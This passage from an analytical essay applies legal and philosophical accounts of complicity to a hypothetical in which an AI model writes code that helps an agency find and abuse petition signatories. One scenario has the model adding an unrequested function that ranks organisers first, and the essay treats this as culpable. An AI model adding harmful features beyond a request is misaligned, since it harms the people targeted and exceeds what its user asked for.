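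The criticism seems right about what counts as an act, though the article concedes that the companies would probably have won anyway. They did not know about the attack, and their help had little connection with it. Those two facts justify the result better than the companies' supposed passivity does, and they would still protect telephone companies and email providers.

Keller (2023), in *What the Supreme Court Says Platforms Do*, objects to the Court's description of the facts. Twitter had told the Court that it had closed 630,000 ISIS accounts, but the opinion barely mentions removals. The Court wrote that the companies had "perhaps" blocked some ISIS content and, in a footnote, that they had "attempted" to remove at least some accounts and posts. All three companies checked uploads against known images of child abuse. They also ranked posts partly by what the posts contained, so "agnostic"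 was at best a loose description. Keller points out that the case was at an early stage, when only the plaintiffs' allegations counted, and that the legal question was whether the companies were passive towards ISIS. A company should not lose the defence of passivity because it removes harmful material elsewhere.

### Guns and internet connections

The Supreme Court applied the same ideas to a physical product in *Smith & Wesson*. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for violence that drug cartels commit with the companies' guns. A federal statute blocks most such suits, except those against companies that knowingly break gun laws, so Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales by gun dealers. It alleged that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew to be dishonest, failed to control how dealers sold their guns, and designed guns to appeal to cartels, including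 a pistol with an image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

The Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in June 2025. Kagan wrote that there was little doubt some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that a manufacturer had helped with, or even named the dishonest dealers. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that a manufacturer knew what individual dealers did. The manufacturers also sold to everyone on the same terms, unlike the pharmacy in *Direct Sales*. The design of the guns did not help Mexico's case either, because many law-abiding people buy the same guns.

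Kagan derives three principles from the earlier cases. First, accomplice liability is usually for specific wrongful acts, and a claim about a whole category of misconduct requires help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Second, liability usually requires an act rather than an omission. Third, routine business that occasionally assists a crime is unlikely to create liability, even if the merchant knows that some customers will misuse the goods.

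In *Smith & Wesson*, the manufacturers did not know who the wrongdoers were. The company in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) knew more. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

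The Supreme Court reversed that outcome in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended customers to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service was tailored to it, meaning that it had no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe and doing too little to stop them is not enough. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Court seems to have rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

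In a separate opinion in *Cox*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that the company should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She imagines a customer who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because the other company in town cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him one without risking liability.

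Sotomayor would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which in her view allows a court to infer intent from near-certain knowledge. A person who gives someone a gun, knowing for certain that he will shoot somebody with it, can be liable for the shooting even if she does not want it. Cox still wins on this approach because a notice identified only the internet connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

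Her approach is more convincing for serious harm, because the majority's rule does not cover a helper who knows exactly what one customer is about to do. But the Court was interpreting copyright law and said it was reluctant to extend liability beyond what Congress had written into the statute, so *Cox* does not settle what makes someone an accomplice to violence.

### A surveillance system built to order

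The facts alleged in *Cisco* are the closest to the record-matching example. The plaintiffs belong to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999. They say the Party wanted a national system to track Falun Gong members, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build one. Cisco, an American technology company, allegedly pursued the contract, and its brochures at Chinese trade shows advertised its services as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers in California then allegedly built a system that identified individual members from their internet activity. The authorities used it to arrest and torture thousands of people. No court has tested these allegations at a trial.

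The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US federal courts for violations of international law but does not say which violations. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges could recognise a few new claims under the statute, with great caution. In June 2026 the Court decided six to three that they cannot recognise any, because creating new kinds of lawsuit is a job for Congress and these suits interfere with foreign policy. There can be no claim under the statute for aiding torture if there is none for the torture itself.

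One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the torture statute. He lost because the word "subjects" in that statute does not cover aiding torture. Only Sotomayor disagreed on that point.

The Court therefore never decided whether liability required Cisco to want the torture or only to know about it. Lower courts had disagreed: in 2009, the federal appeals court in New York required purpose in a case about an oil company in Sudan, while the federal appeals court in California accepted knowledge as enough in *Cisco* itself.

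In her dissent in *Cisco*, Sotomayor accuses the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She argues that judges could weigh foreign-policy concerns case by case, and that in this case both Congress and the government had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. She also cites research that found only 300 suits under the statute up to 2022. On the torture statute, she argues that a company that equips a torture chamber subjects people to torture, as does an informant who supplies private facts so that the torturer can exploit the victim's weaknesses.

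The people in her examples certainly deserve blame, but it is less clear whether "subjects" covers them. Justices Kagan and Jackson, who joined most of her dissent, thought the word did not. Both disputes are about what Congress has authorised, so the ruling does little to show how guilty a company would be if it did what the plaintiffs allege.

### The developer as defendant

Prosecutors or detainees bringing a case against the developer in the record-matching example would first have to identify a crime or other wrong. If that country's law allows people to be arrested for signing a banned petition, nobody could be an accomplice to the arrests under that law, but the beatings would be criminal almost anywhere.

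Assistance would be fairly easy to prove, since the code helped the agency find the people the guards beat. The developer could not argue that the model acted independently, because the law does not treat a model as a person, and running a service that writes code is the developer's own act.

The case would fail on state of mind. The developer's staff had never heard of the contractor, the agency or the petition. At most, they knew that some of their many users would use the code they received to do harm, which is what the manufacturers knew in *Smith & Wesson*. The contractor also stood between the developer and the agency, much as the distributors stood between the manufacturers and the dealers. The developer would win under English and German law too, since it neither intended to help with any crime nor knew that one was planned.

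The developer's position would be worse if it had advertised its model to security agencies as a way of finding dissidents. A court could then infer purpose, as the plaintiffs in *Cisco* hoped to show from the brochures. Its position would also be worse if the contractor had told the model that the agency would beat everyone it found, though this change is harder to assess. The information would be on the developer's computers, but perhaps no employee ever read it. In *Gamble*, the Coal Board had to answer for what its clerk knew. None of the four Supreme Court rulings decides whether a company also knows what a customer has told its model.

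The contractor faces more legal risk than the developer, because it chose its customer and could have asked what the product was for. If it knew about the beatings and sold the product anyway, it could be guilty in England. *Cisco* would prevent the detainees from suing the contractor under the two federal statutes, but that ruling concerns access to American courts and does not make the contractor's help lawful.

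### A human coder who did the same work

Suppose the contractor had given the job to its own programmer. He writes the same code, the agency uses it, and the guards beat the people it finds. Whether he is an accomplice depends on what he knew and wanted when he wrote the code. The last column assumes that the beatings were part of an attack on civilians large enough to be a crime against humanity.

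| The coder's state of mind | *Model Penal Code* | English law | German law | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He knew only the format of the lists | No | No | No | No |
| He thought the agency might beat some of the people it found | No | Probably not | Usually not | No |
| He knew the guards would beat them all, but wanted only his pay | Not without other evidence of purpose | Yes | Probably yes | Disputed |
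| He wanted the guards to beat them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the coder had only the information the model had, he would not be an accomplice in any jurisdiction. In practice he would probably have known more. He might have seen the agency's name on an invoice or heard colleagues discuss the petition, whereas the model had only what the contractor typed.

Replacing the coder with a model could matter most in the third row. An English court can convict a human coder who carries on after the contractor tells him about the beatings. If a model is told the same thing and writes the code, it cannot be guilty of a crime, and its developer may have no employee who knew. In that case, the contractor is the only criminal accomplice. The difference is smaller under the *Model Penal Code*, because a coder who wanted only his pay might also avoid conviction.

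### How a model that writes code differs from a platform

A developer would probably compare itself with Twitter or Cox. *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, already lists generative AI among the services that *Cox* may affect. The comparison fits the developer's knowledge of its users in general, since all three companies serve huge numbers of people on the same terms.

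The comparison with Twitter is weaker for what the service does. ISIS members wrote the posts that Twitter displayed, whereas the contractor had no matching code until the model wrote it. Even if a court accepted that recommending a post is passive, it would struggle to say the same of writing a program to a customer's specification. The plaintiffs would not need to show that the developer had a duty to intervene, because they would be complaining about something the developer did.

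A model also has to process the content of a request to write the code it asks for, whereas Thomas relied on the platforms seeming to transmit most content without inspecting it. The developer's logs may connect one piece of code with one customer on one date, which is the kind of specific transaction that Mexico could not identify. If the request mentions the agency's plans, the logs also contain what Sotomayor found missing in *Cox*, knowledge of who was going to do what.

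The special-treatment test is meant to establish whether a company took the wrongdoer's side, and treating customers equally is only one sign that it did not. The developer can reasonably say that the contractor received no favours, since every customer gets code written to order. But a gunsmith who makes every customer's gun to measure can still be an accomplice if one of them tells him whom he is going to shoot.

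Code made to order is not necessarily "tailored" to a crime in the sense used in *Cox*. The matching code fits the contractor's lists, but a hospital could use it with small changes, so it has substantial lawful uses. Such uses would be much harder to show if the contractor had also asked for a function that ranks the signatories by how often they have criticised the government. The model as a whole would still have many lawful uses, and *Cox* does not specify whether a court should assess the model or the function. The function seems the better choice because it is what the contractor asked for and received.

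## What makes a helper morally complicit

If the contractor knew about the beatings and wanted only its fee, an English court could convict it, while a court applying the *Model Penal Code* probably could not. The contractor did the same thing in both cases, so these rules can't settle whether it acted wrongly. Philosophers' accounts of moral complicity differ mainly on whether a helper must make a difference to the wrong and whether she must share the wrongdoer's aim.

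### Helping through someone else's choice

The legal scholar Sanford Kadish argued in 1985 that we need the idea of complicity because people act freely. According to Bazargan-Forward's explanation of the argument in *Complicity* (2017), a cause in Kadish's sense makes its effect necessary, but a person could always have chosen differently. We can therefore influence a free act by making it more likely, but we can't cause it. The contractor did not cause the beatings in this sense, because the guards could have left the prisoners alone. The idea of complicity lets us hold the contractor responsible anyway.

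Bazargan-Forward objects with two cases. In one, a man asks a friend to kill his enemy and thinks there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it. In the other, he builds a machine that has a 60% chance of killing the enemy. The enemy dies in both cases, and in both the man seems liable because he culpably brought about a death. The tests for causation discussed earlier support this objection, since they treat the officer's order as one more condition of the beatings.

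But the man wants his enemy dead in both cases, whereas the contractor may want only to be paid. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) considers helpers who take a risk without intending any crime. A bedridden employee gives a known burglar the combination to his employer's safe so the burglar can fetch him some records. The employee realises that the burglar may come back to steal, and the burglar does. The employee would not normally be an accomplice in law, although a person who recklessly causes a death directly can be guilty of manslaughter.

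Kadish asks what could justify this difference. He thinks the law could punish such helpers without burdening honest traders too heavily, and that the real obstacle is an individualist belief that we aren't responsible for other people's actions. He finds this belief hard to justify, though he doesn't recommend changing the law. A contractor that has read reports of beatings and sells anyway is in much the same position as the employee, and the guards' freedom doesn't seem to excuse the contractor morally.

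In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) agrees that accomplices act through other people's choices but thinks they are still causes. If a woman pays a hitman to kill her enemy, the killing is a straightforward consequence of the payment. The hitman might change his mind, just as the wind might change after someone throws a ball. But the woman has not killed anyone, because killing means causing a death other than by contributing to someone else's killing. The same is true of torture. Principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices make theirs "through principals".

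One problem for this account is help that the wrongdoer didn't need, such as tools lent to a burglar who would have got in without them. Gardner replies that the lender replaced a burglary she had no part in with one she contributed to. The first doesn't offset the second, because she has to justify only the burglary she helped with. He gives a similar answer to an arms dealer who says somebody else would have sold the weapons. The dealer can cite those other sales in his defence only if he sold his own weapons to prevent them, which he plainly did not.

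Gardner's reply leaves room for an honest version of the excuse. *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (Donohue 2021) discusses a case adapted from Bernard Williams, in which a chemist considers a job at a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If he took the job to keep the other chemist out, he could at least offer that as a justification, though Donohue thinks working there would still make him complicit. The model in the record-matching example has no such justification, since it did not write the code in order to keep the programmer from writing it.

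### Taking part in a joint wrong

In February 1945, British and American bombers started a firestorm in Dresden that killed about 25,000 people, or 35,000 by the older figure that the philosopher Christopher Kutz uses. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, each crewman could say he was responsible for nothing, and only the planners would be left to blame.

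Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, concludes that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for what the group does, even if their own contribution made no difference. What each participant owes depends on their position. The article *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes the obligations of a crewman who took part in firebombing a German city as including regret, memory, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. An American who had stayed home in Iowa would not have the same connection to the firestorm.

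Dresden may not be the best case for this view. Lepora and Goodin point out in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that in ordinary bombing raids, each crew's bombs usually kill some people whom no other bombs would have killed. Bazargan-Forward gives a clearer example, in which hundreds of criminals donate to a fund for hiring an assassin. They give far more than he charges, so one donor's money may go unspent, yet she still seems to share responsibility for the murder.

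According to Bazargan-Forward, this is because she authorised the killing. If someone agrees to act on our behalf, we can be responsible for what they foreseeably do in pursuit of our goal, even if we had no influence on it. In the record-matching example, this makes the contractor responsible for what the model did at the contractor's request. It doesn't make the model responsible for what the contractor did, because the contractor wasn't acting on the model's behalf.

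Donohue reports that Kutz holds all employees of a company that makes chemical weapons accountable to the victims, even those who don't know what it makes, provided that they work there voluntarily and could easily find out. She objects that this approach can't distinguish between employees. Suppose sexual harassment is common at the company. It isn't one of the company's aims, so on Kutz's view no one is complicit in it merely by working there. If we extend the view to everything that happens at the company, everyone is complicit, including those who reported the harassment.

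Donohue proposes that people can also become complicit by failing in a duty to influence someone else's decision, as when a friend listens to a student's plan to cheat on an exam and doesn't object. On this view, the fact that the model didn't ask what the lists were for could matter even if asking would have changed nothing. But we would first have to show that it had a duty to ask.

### Lepora and Goodin's formula

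Aid agencies in conflict zones sometimes have to supply a warlord in order to reach people who are starving. Chiara Lepora, who has worked as a doctor in such zones, and the philosopher Robert Goodin hold that a helper is complicit if her act contributed, or might have contributed, to someone else's wrong. She must also have known, or have been in a position where she could and should have known, that her act could contribute and that the other person's action was wrong. On their account, she does not have to share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in the act. If her actions are themselves part of the wrong, she is more than complicit, and Lepora and Goodin call her a co-principal.

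They then ask how blameworthy a complicit act is. In the symbols used in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, their formula is:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the helper's blameworthiness for complicity. It depends on four factors:

- *BF*, badness: how bad the principal wrongdoing is.
- *RF*, responsibility: whether the helper acted voluntarily, whether she knew she was contributing, and whether she knew the act was wrong. For both kinds of knowledge, it is enough that she could and should have known.
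- *CF*, contribution: how central the help was, how close it was to the wrong, whether it could be reversed, when it came, what part the helper had in the planning, and how far she adjusted her actions to the plan.
- *SP*, shared purpose: how far she shared the wrongdoer's aims.

Badness refers to the wrong itself, so the wrongdoer's excuse does not reduce it. In an example from Lepora and Goodin, Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because he acts freely and Jim does not. Similarly, a threat from the guards' commander to shoot any guard who refused to beat prisoners would reduce the guards' blame but not the contractor's.

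If any of the three conditions for responsibility is missing, RF is zero and so is the whole result. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it. If shared purpose is zero, the first half of the formula can still be positive. That figure is the blame before we consider anything in the helper's favour. An aid worker who feeds a warlord's soldiers may be choosing the lesser evil, but Lepora and Goodin still count her contribution as a wrong.

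The second half of the formula is harder to accept, because it leaves out badness. If every factor runs from 0 to 1, someone who freely and knowingly gives a little help with a petty theft, and fully shares the thief's purpose, scores more than 1. Someone who knowingly provides essential help with a massacre, but does it only for money, scores at most 1. Multiplying shared purpose by badness would remove this result. As it stands, the formula is more useful for listing relevant questions than for measuring blame.

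### Scoring the record-matching example

Scoring the model requires some assumptions that Lepora and Goodin don't supply. Each factor again runs from 0 to 1, and responsibility is the product of its three parts. Shared purpose is 0, since nothing suggests that beating prisoners was one of the model's goals. We score knowledge that beating prisoners is wrong at 1. Voluntariness is also 1 if being able to refuse or ask a question is enough, though not everyone would accept that. Badness is a value judgement, and we set it at 0.8 so that killings can score higher.

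The contribution factor is more difficult. Lepora and Goodin measure how central some help is by listing the ways the wrong might happen, weighting each by its probability, and finding the share in which the help is necessary. Suppose the agency would find the dissidents through a product containing the model's code with probability 0.6, through the same product with the programmer's code with probability 0.2, and through informers with probability 0.2. The model's code is necessary only for the first, so its centrality is 0.6. But if we treat the first two as a single way, "buying the product", the code's centrality is 0, because the programmer could have written a substitute.

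The other parts of the factor mostly favour the model. The contractor, the officer and the guards all had decisions to make after the model wrote the code, and the contractor could still have abandoned the project. The model also had no role in the agency's planning. An overall contribution of 0.2 seems reasonable, but Lepora and Goodin give no rule for combining the six parts, so this figure is a guess.

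That leaves the model's knowledge that it was contributing, which depends on what the contractor told it:

| Version of the example | Knowledge of contributing | Contribution | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knew only the format of the lists and had no reason to ask more | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| It knew only the format but should have asked | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| The contractor mentioned the agency and the petition | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
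| The same, but we judge contribution by centrality alone | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| The same, but the model did not act voluntarily | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

The score triples between the third row and the fourth because contribution is measured differently, and the facts give no reason to prefer either measure. The 0.3 in the second row is also doubtful. If "should have known" counts the same as knowing, the figure should be 1 and the score becomes 0.16, slightly higher than the score for a model that the contractor had actually told about the petition.

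We can be more confident about which changes in the facts affect the model's blame. If the model neither knew nor should have known that it was contributing, its blame is zero, however terrible the beatings were. If it did know, its small contribution reduces its blame but does not remove it.

The summary of the book describes a researcher who improves facial recognition as a contributor to later harm who may not be to blame. It classes consultants as co-principals when they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. This suggests that the contractor is a contributor, like the researcher, if it sold the agency a standard product. If it adapted the product to find people who had signed the petition, it is more like the consultants, and the formula for complicity does not apply.

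### Cooperation with wrongdoing in Catholic ethics

Catholic theologians classified kinds of help for centuries before these accounts appeared. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a servant commits no mortal sin if, out of fear, he holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to rape a woman. *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (Flannery, 2021) traces the distinction between formal and material cooperation to debates in the century before that ruling. Alphonsus Liguori, an influential eighteenth-century theologian, later adopted the distinction.

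The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Moral Reflections on Vaccines Prepared from Cells Derived from Aborted Human Fetuses* (2006) sets out the usual definitions of cooperation in wrongdoing. A person who helps a wrongdoer cooperates formally if she shares the wrongdoer's intention, which is always wrong, and materially if she does not. Material cooperation is immediate if she helps carry out the act itself, and mediate if she supplies the means. Mediate cooperation can be proximate or remote, depending on its distance from the act in time or in material connection.

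MoMinee and Bellocq (2023), in *Cooperation with Past Evil*, illustrate types of cooperation with the example of a merchant who sells wine to a man who will get drunk on it. The merchant's cooperation is mediate but proximate. If he opened the bottle and handed it to the man to drink on the spot, it would be immediate. The woman who stocks the shelves and the worker who picked the grapes cooperate only remotely. Material cooperation is permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends a good result, the evil is not the means to the good, and the good is important enough to justify tolerating the evil.

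The last condition adds the helper's reason for helping, which Lepora and Goodin's formula leaves out. The Academy judged that parents who use vaccines grown in cell lines from abortions carried out decades earlier cooperate only very remotely in those abortions. It said parents may vaccinate their children if there is no alternative and the health risks are serious, but should also press for other vaccines. The Academy was stricter with the companies that make and sell the vaccines.

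In the record-matching example, a contractor that knows about the beatings cooperates materially, and its fee does not justify doing so. The model's position again depends on what it knew. The Academy says the problem of cooperation arises when someone perceives a link between their own act and another person's wrong. A model that knows only the format of the lists perceives no such link. If the contractor mentions the petition, the model needs a good reason to continue. Hospitals' need for matching code would not be enough, because refusing this contractor would not take anything away from hospitals.

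"Remote" is an imprecise term. The model may have written the code a year before the arrests, which makes its help remote in time, but the code was running inside the product when the agency found the addresses. MoMinee and Bellocq acknowledge that scholars still disagree about exactly what these distinctions mean.

### A helper with no stake in the project

Suppose the model doesn't care about money, the agency or the dissidents. On Lepora and Goodin's account, doing only what the contractor asked would not be enough to excuse a human programmer with the same attitude. They say that a scientist who helps to build a nuclear bomb is complicit in producing it, even if he does technical work purely for pay and to someone else's specification.

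Indifference is no excuse on Kutz's account either, since people can take part in a project without caring about its aims. If the model had worked for months as an agent inside the agency, finding dissidents and passing their addresses to the officer, it would have been doing its part in the agency's work. It would then be complicit on Kutz's account, provided that a model can have intentions at all. But in the record-matching example, the model answered a single request, and the only joint project it knew of was writing some software, which is not wrong. It had not joined the agency's project, so it is not complicit on Kutz's account.

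This result is too lenient if the contractor had told the model that the agency would beat everyone it found. The model would then have known exactly what its help was for, even though it is unclear whether it would have acted jointly with anyone, since it would have written one piece of code and had nothing more to do with the agency. In a similar example from Bazargan-Forward, a woman sees strangers robbing a bank she has a grudge against, and she delays the police by pretending to need help. The robbers never learn of her, so she does not act jointly with them, but she is surely complicit in the robbery. Lepora and Goodin deal better with both cases because they ask only whether the helper contributed and what she knew or should have known.

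The drawback of their account is that it seems to count a great many people as complicit. Suppose the electricity company supplies the detention centre and has read about the beatings. It acts voluntarily, knows that its power keeps the centre running, and knows that beating prisoners is wrong. If its contribution is 0.001 and badness is again 0.8, its blameworthiness is 0.0008. The same reasoning applies to the baker who delivers the guards' bread, and the formula has no minimum below which a person stops being complicit.

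Lepora and Goodin could reply that a tiny figure means very little blame, which the benefits of supplying electricity easily outweigh. That reply works for the electricity company, since prisoners need light and heating too. But it still seems wrong to say the baker has done something he needs to justify. The worry about burdening honest traders applies here, and it may be better to call remote suppliers complicit only if they have a specific reason to refuse this customer. The account does at least exclude suppliers who could not have known, or had no duty to find out, which in practice covers most people who sell ordinary goods to strangers.

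### Contributions too small to notice

Some contributions seem to make no difference because each one is so small. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

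Parfit's torturers are clearly doing wrong. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself. He applies this to people who know that enough others are acting the same way. They need not have agreed on a plan, so the principle applies to some cases without the kind of joint project Kutz describes.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan replied in 2011 that some turns in such cases must make a noticeable difference. If we ask a victim after each turn whether he feels worse than he did at the start, he will say no after the first turn and yes after the last. His answer must change after some turn, which Kagan takes to show that he noticed a difference. A torturer doesn't know which turns these will be, but he can work out the average harm per torturer. A thousand torturers cause a thousand people severe pain, so each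 can expect to cause as much suffering as torturing one person would. Critics object that the victim's answer might change without his pain feeling any different.

That objection is weaker for arrests, because the police either find a person or they don't. Suppose the contractor divides its project into 1,000 small requests, and the model's answers together let the agency find 300 people it would otherwise have missed. Most of the answers might make no difference by themselves, but on average each accounts for 0.3 of an arrest. If the model had information showing what the project was for, the small effect of each answer would not excuse its help. If it handled every request in a separate conversation, however, it might have had no evidence that the other 999 existed.

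Kagan's reply does not cover every case. The donors to the assassination fund gave far more than the killer charged, so a donor who knew this could be almost certain that her gift would change nothing. We need something like Parfit's principle, Kutz's joint participation or Bazargan-Forward's authorisation to explain why she is still responsible for the murder.

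## What the model knew or should have known

Lepora and Goodin would consider the model blameless for the beatings if it neither knew nor should have known that it was contributing to a wrong. Courts ask similar questions about accomplices. If a human programmer reads that an agency beats its prisoners, understands the sentence and carries on working, we say he knew, without asking what his knowledge consisted of. We have to ask this about a model because the usual signs of knowledge can conflict.

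### What could count as a model's knowledge

The easiest sign to check is the information in the model's input. If the contractor mentioned the petition, the log will contain it. The law sometimes treats having information as enough, as when a letter delivered to a company's office counts as notice although nobody opened it. But such a rule settles who is responsible when a letter goes unread, without showing that anyone knew its contents. Similarly, a model that receives 900 files can write its code without being affected by the comment in file 612. The model may also have relevant information from training. If the contractor names the agency, the model may already have learned from news reports in its training data how that agency treats prisoners, even if the conversation never mentions it.

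The model's written output is better evidence that it recognized a fact. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning they write out before they answer. If it contained the words "these are probably government critics", the developer would find it hard to argue that the model had not identified them as likely critics. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns that models do not always include everything that influences them in the chain of thought. They can also write down reasons that had no influence.

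Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder turns activations into a written description. If the description mentioned dissidents while the model was writing the matching function, the idea was probably present in some form. This wouldn't show that the model believed it, since similar activations might occur if the model considered the idea and rejected it. Anthropic also warns that the tool sometimes makes things up.

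Finally, an investigator can replay the request with hospital patients in place of petition signatories. If the model asks what the lists are for only when they contain signatories, it can tell the two cases apart, whatever it writes about them. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true, and on that view this difference in behaviour would be the best evidence available. The test is inconclusive if the model behaves the same way in both cases. It may have missed the difference, or detected it and carried on, and those deserve very different judgements.

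When judging a model's conduct, we can say it knew a fact if it had the information and its words, activations or behaviour give good evidence that the information registered. Courts infer human knowledge in much the same way, from what defendants read, said and did. A critic could object that knowledge in the legal or moral sense means awareness, and nobody has shown that a model is aware of anything. This seems a sound objection to the claim that a model deserves blame, but judging its conduct doesn't require showing that it was aware.

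### Wilful blindness and constructive knowledge

Wilful blindness means avoiding confirmation of a fact that one already strongly suspects. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He admitted that he had known about the compartment but said he hadn't known what was in it. An appeals court upheld his conviction because deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge.

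The U.S. Supreme Court set out two requirements for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it was a copy. The *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The Code doesn't mention deliberate steps to avoid learning of the fact.

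Constructive knowledge is what we treat someone as knowing, whether or not they suspected it, because a reasonable agent in the same position would have known it. A contractor that never looks up its customer has constructive knowledge of anything that ten minutes' reading would have revealed. Constructive knowledge can be enough for negligence, but it rarely makes anyone a criminal accomplice.

Suppose the developer instructs its model never to ask why a customer wants a piece of code. The developer is wilfully blind if its staff suspected this contractor and wanted to avoid a record of its answer. If the aim was to save customers' time, the instruction may be careless, but it isn't wilful blindness. A model might show something similar to wilful blindness on its own, for example by writing that a folder called "detention orders" looks worrying and then opening all the folders except that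 one. But a model that skips a folder to save time leaves nearly the same record, so an investigator would need the chain of thought or a replay to tell why the model skipped it.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds constructive knowledge into a formula. A party's responsibility is proportional to its causal contribution, multiplied by 1 if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen the harm and by 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues chose this objective standard so that nobody can escape responsibility by using poor documentation or weak safety testing to stay ignorant. The formula does prevent that, but it gives a contractor who knew about the beatings the same score as one who only should have known, though most people would blame the first much more. It also leaves out the model, because Hu and colleagues hold that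 only human parties can foresee harm and treat a model as a component belonging to one of them.

If we apply the standard to a model, we have to decide who the reasonable agent is. A careful programmer is the obvious but imperfect comparison. The model can read 900 files in minutes and may recognise the name of an obscure prison in a foreign language, but it can't overhear colleagues or look at an invoice. It seems fair to expect it to use the abilities it has and to excuse it for those it lacks. Comparing it only with other models would be a mistake, because if no model ever asked questions, none would count as careless for failing to ask. Judge Learned Hand dealt with this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs whose barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few other tugs had them either. Hand still held the owners liable,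 reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to take an obvious precaution.

### Four versions of the record-matching example

| What happens | What the model knows | What should prompt a question | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor describes only the format of the lists | That someone wants to match two lists of people | Nothing | The model did nothing wrong |
| The contractor shares its codebase, which has a file called "petition signatories" and a comment, "send hits to the arrest team" | The file name and the comment, if it opened the files | The comment, and probably the file name alone | It should have asked before writing the code, and was careless if it didn't |
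| The contractor writes that the agency will arrest the signatories and beat them | The purpose | Nothing, since it already has the answer | It should have refused, and any help is knowing help |
| The contractor asks only for matching code, and the model adds a function that puts the petition's organisers first | Perhaps that somebody will be hunting these people | Its own reason for adding the function | It is responsible for a harmful part that nobody requested |

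The second version is the hardest to judge, because a clue can be worrying and still have an innocent explanation. Some invented figures show how much the particular clue matters. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests for matching code come from people planning persecution. A file named after petition signatories appears in 50 of those 100 projects, but also in about 500 of the innocent ones, since petition organisers have to remove duplicate names. The chance that a project with such a file is meant for persecution is therefore about 1 in 11. If the comment about an arrest team also appears in 50 of the bad projects, but in only 10 of the innocent ones, the chance for a project with that comment is 5 in 6.

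A 1 in 11 chance of helping to persecute several hundred people is easily high enough to justify asking the contractor a question, which takes a minute to answer. It may be too low to justify refusing, because ten of every eleven people refused would be innocent. If the chance is 5 in 6, the model should continue only if it gets a very good answer.

The contractor might lie and say that it is removing duplicates for the petition's organisers. If the model had seen only the file name, this answer would be believable, and the contractor would be responsible for the deception. But the answer doesn't explain the comment about the arrest team, so a model that had seen the comment could not reasonably accept it. A model that never opened the file containing the comment didn't know about it, but should have known if a careful programmer would have read that file to do the job. A careful programmer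 probably wouldn't have read it for a small change to a date format.

In the third version, the contractor might mention the arrests but not the beatings. The model would then know about the arrests, and what it should have realised about the beatings would be a separate question. If its training data contained reports of beatings in the agency's cells, it had reason to expect more of them. The model should take the contractor's statement seriously even though it could be a joke or part of a test, because people seldom claim a purpose like this for ordinary business software and taking a false claim seriously does little damage.

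The function added in the fourth version looks like strong evidence of knowledge, because putting the organisers first makes sense only if somebody wants to find them first, but the model may have copied a pattern from police software in its training data without working out anything about this project. A replay with neutral file names would help distinguish these explanations. If the function disappears, the model was responding to what the files revealed, but if it remains, the model probably adds such functions to any matching code, which points more to a defect in the model than to knowledge of the agency's plans.

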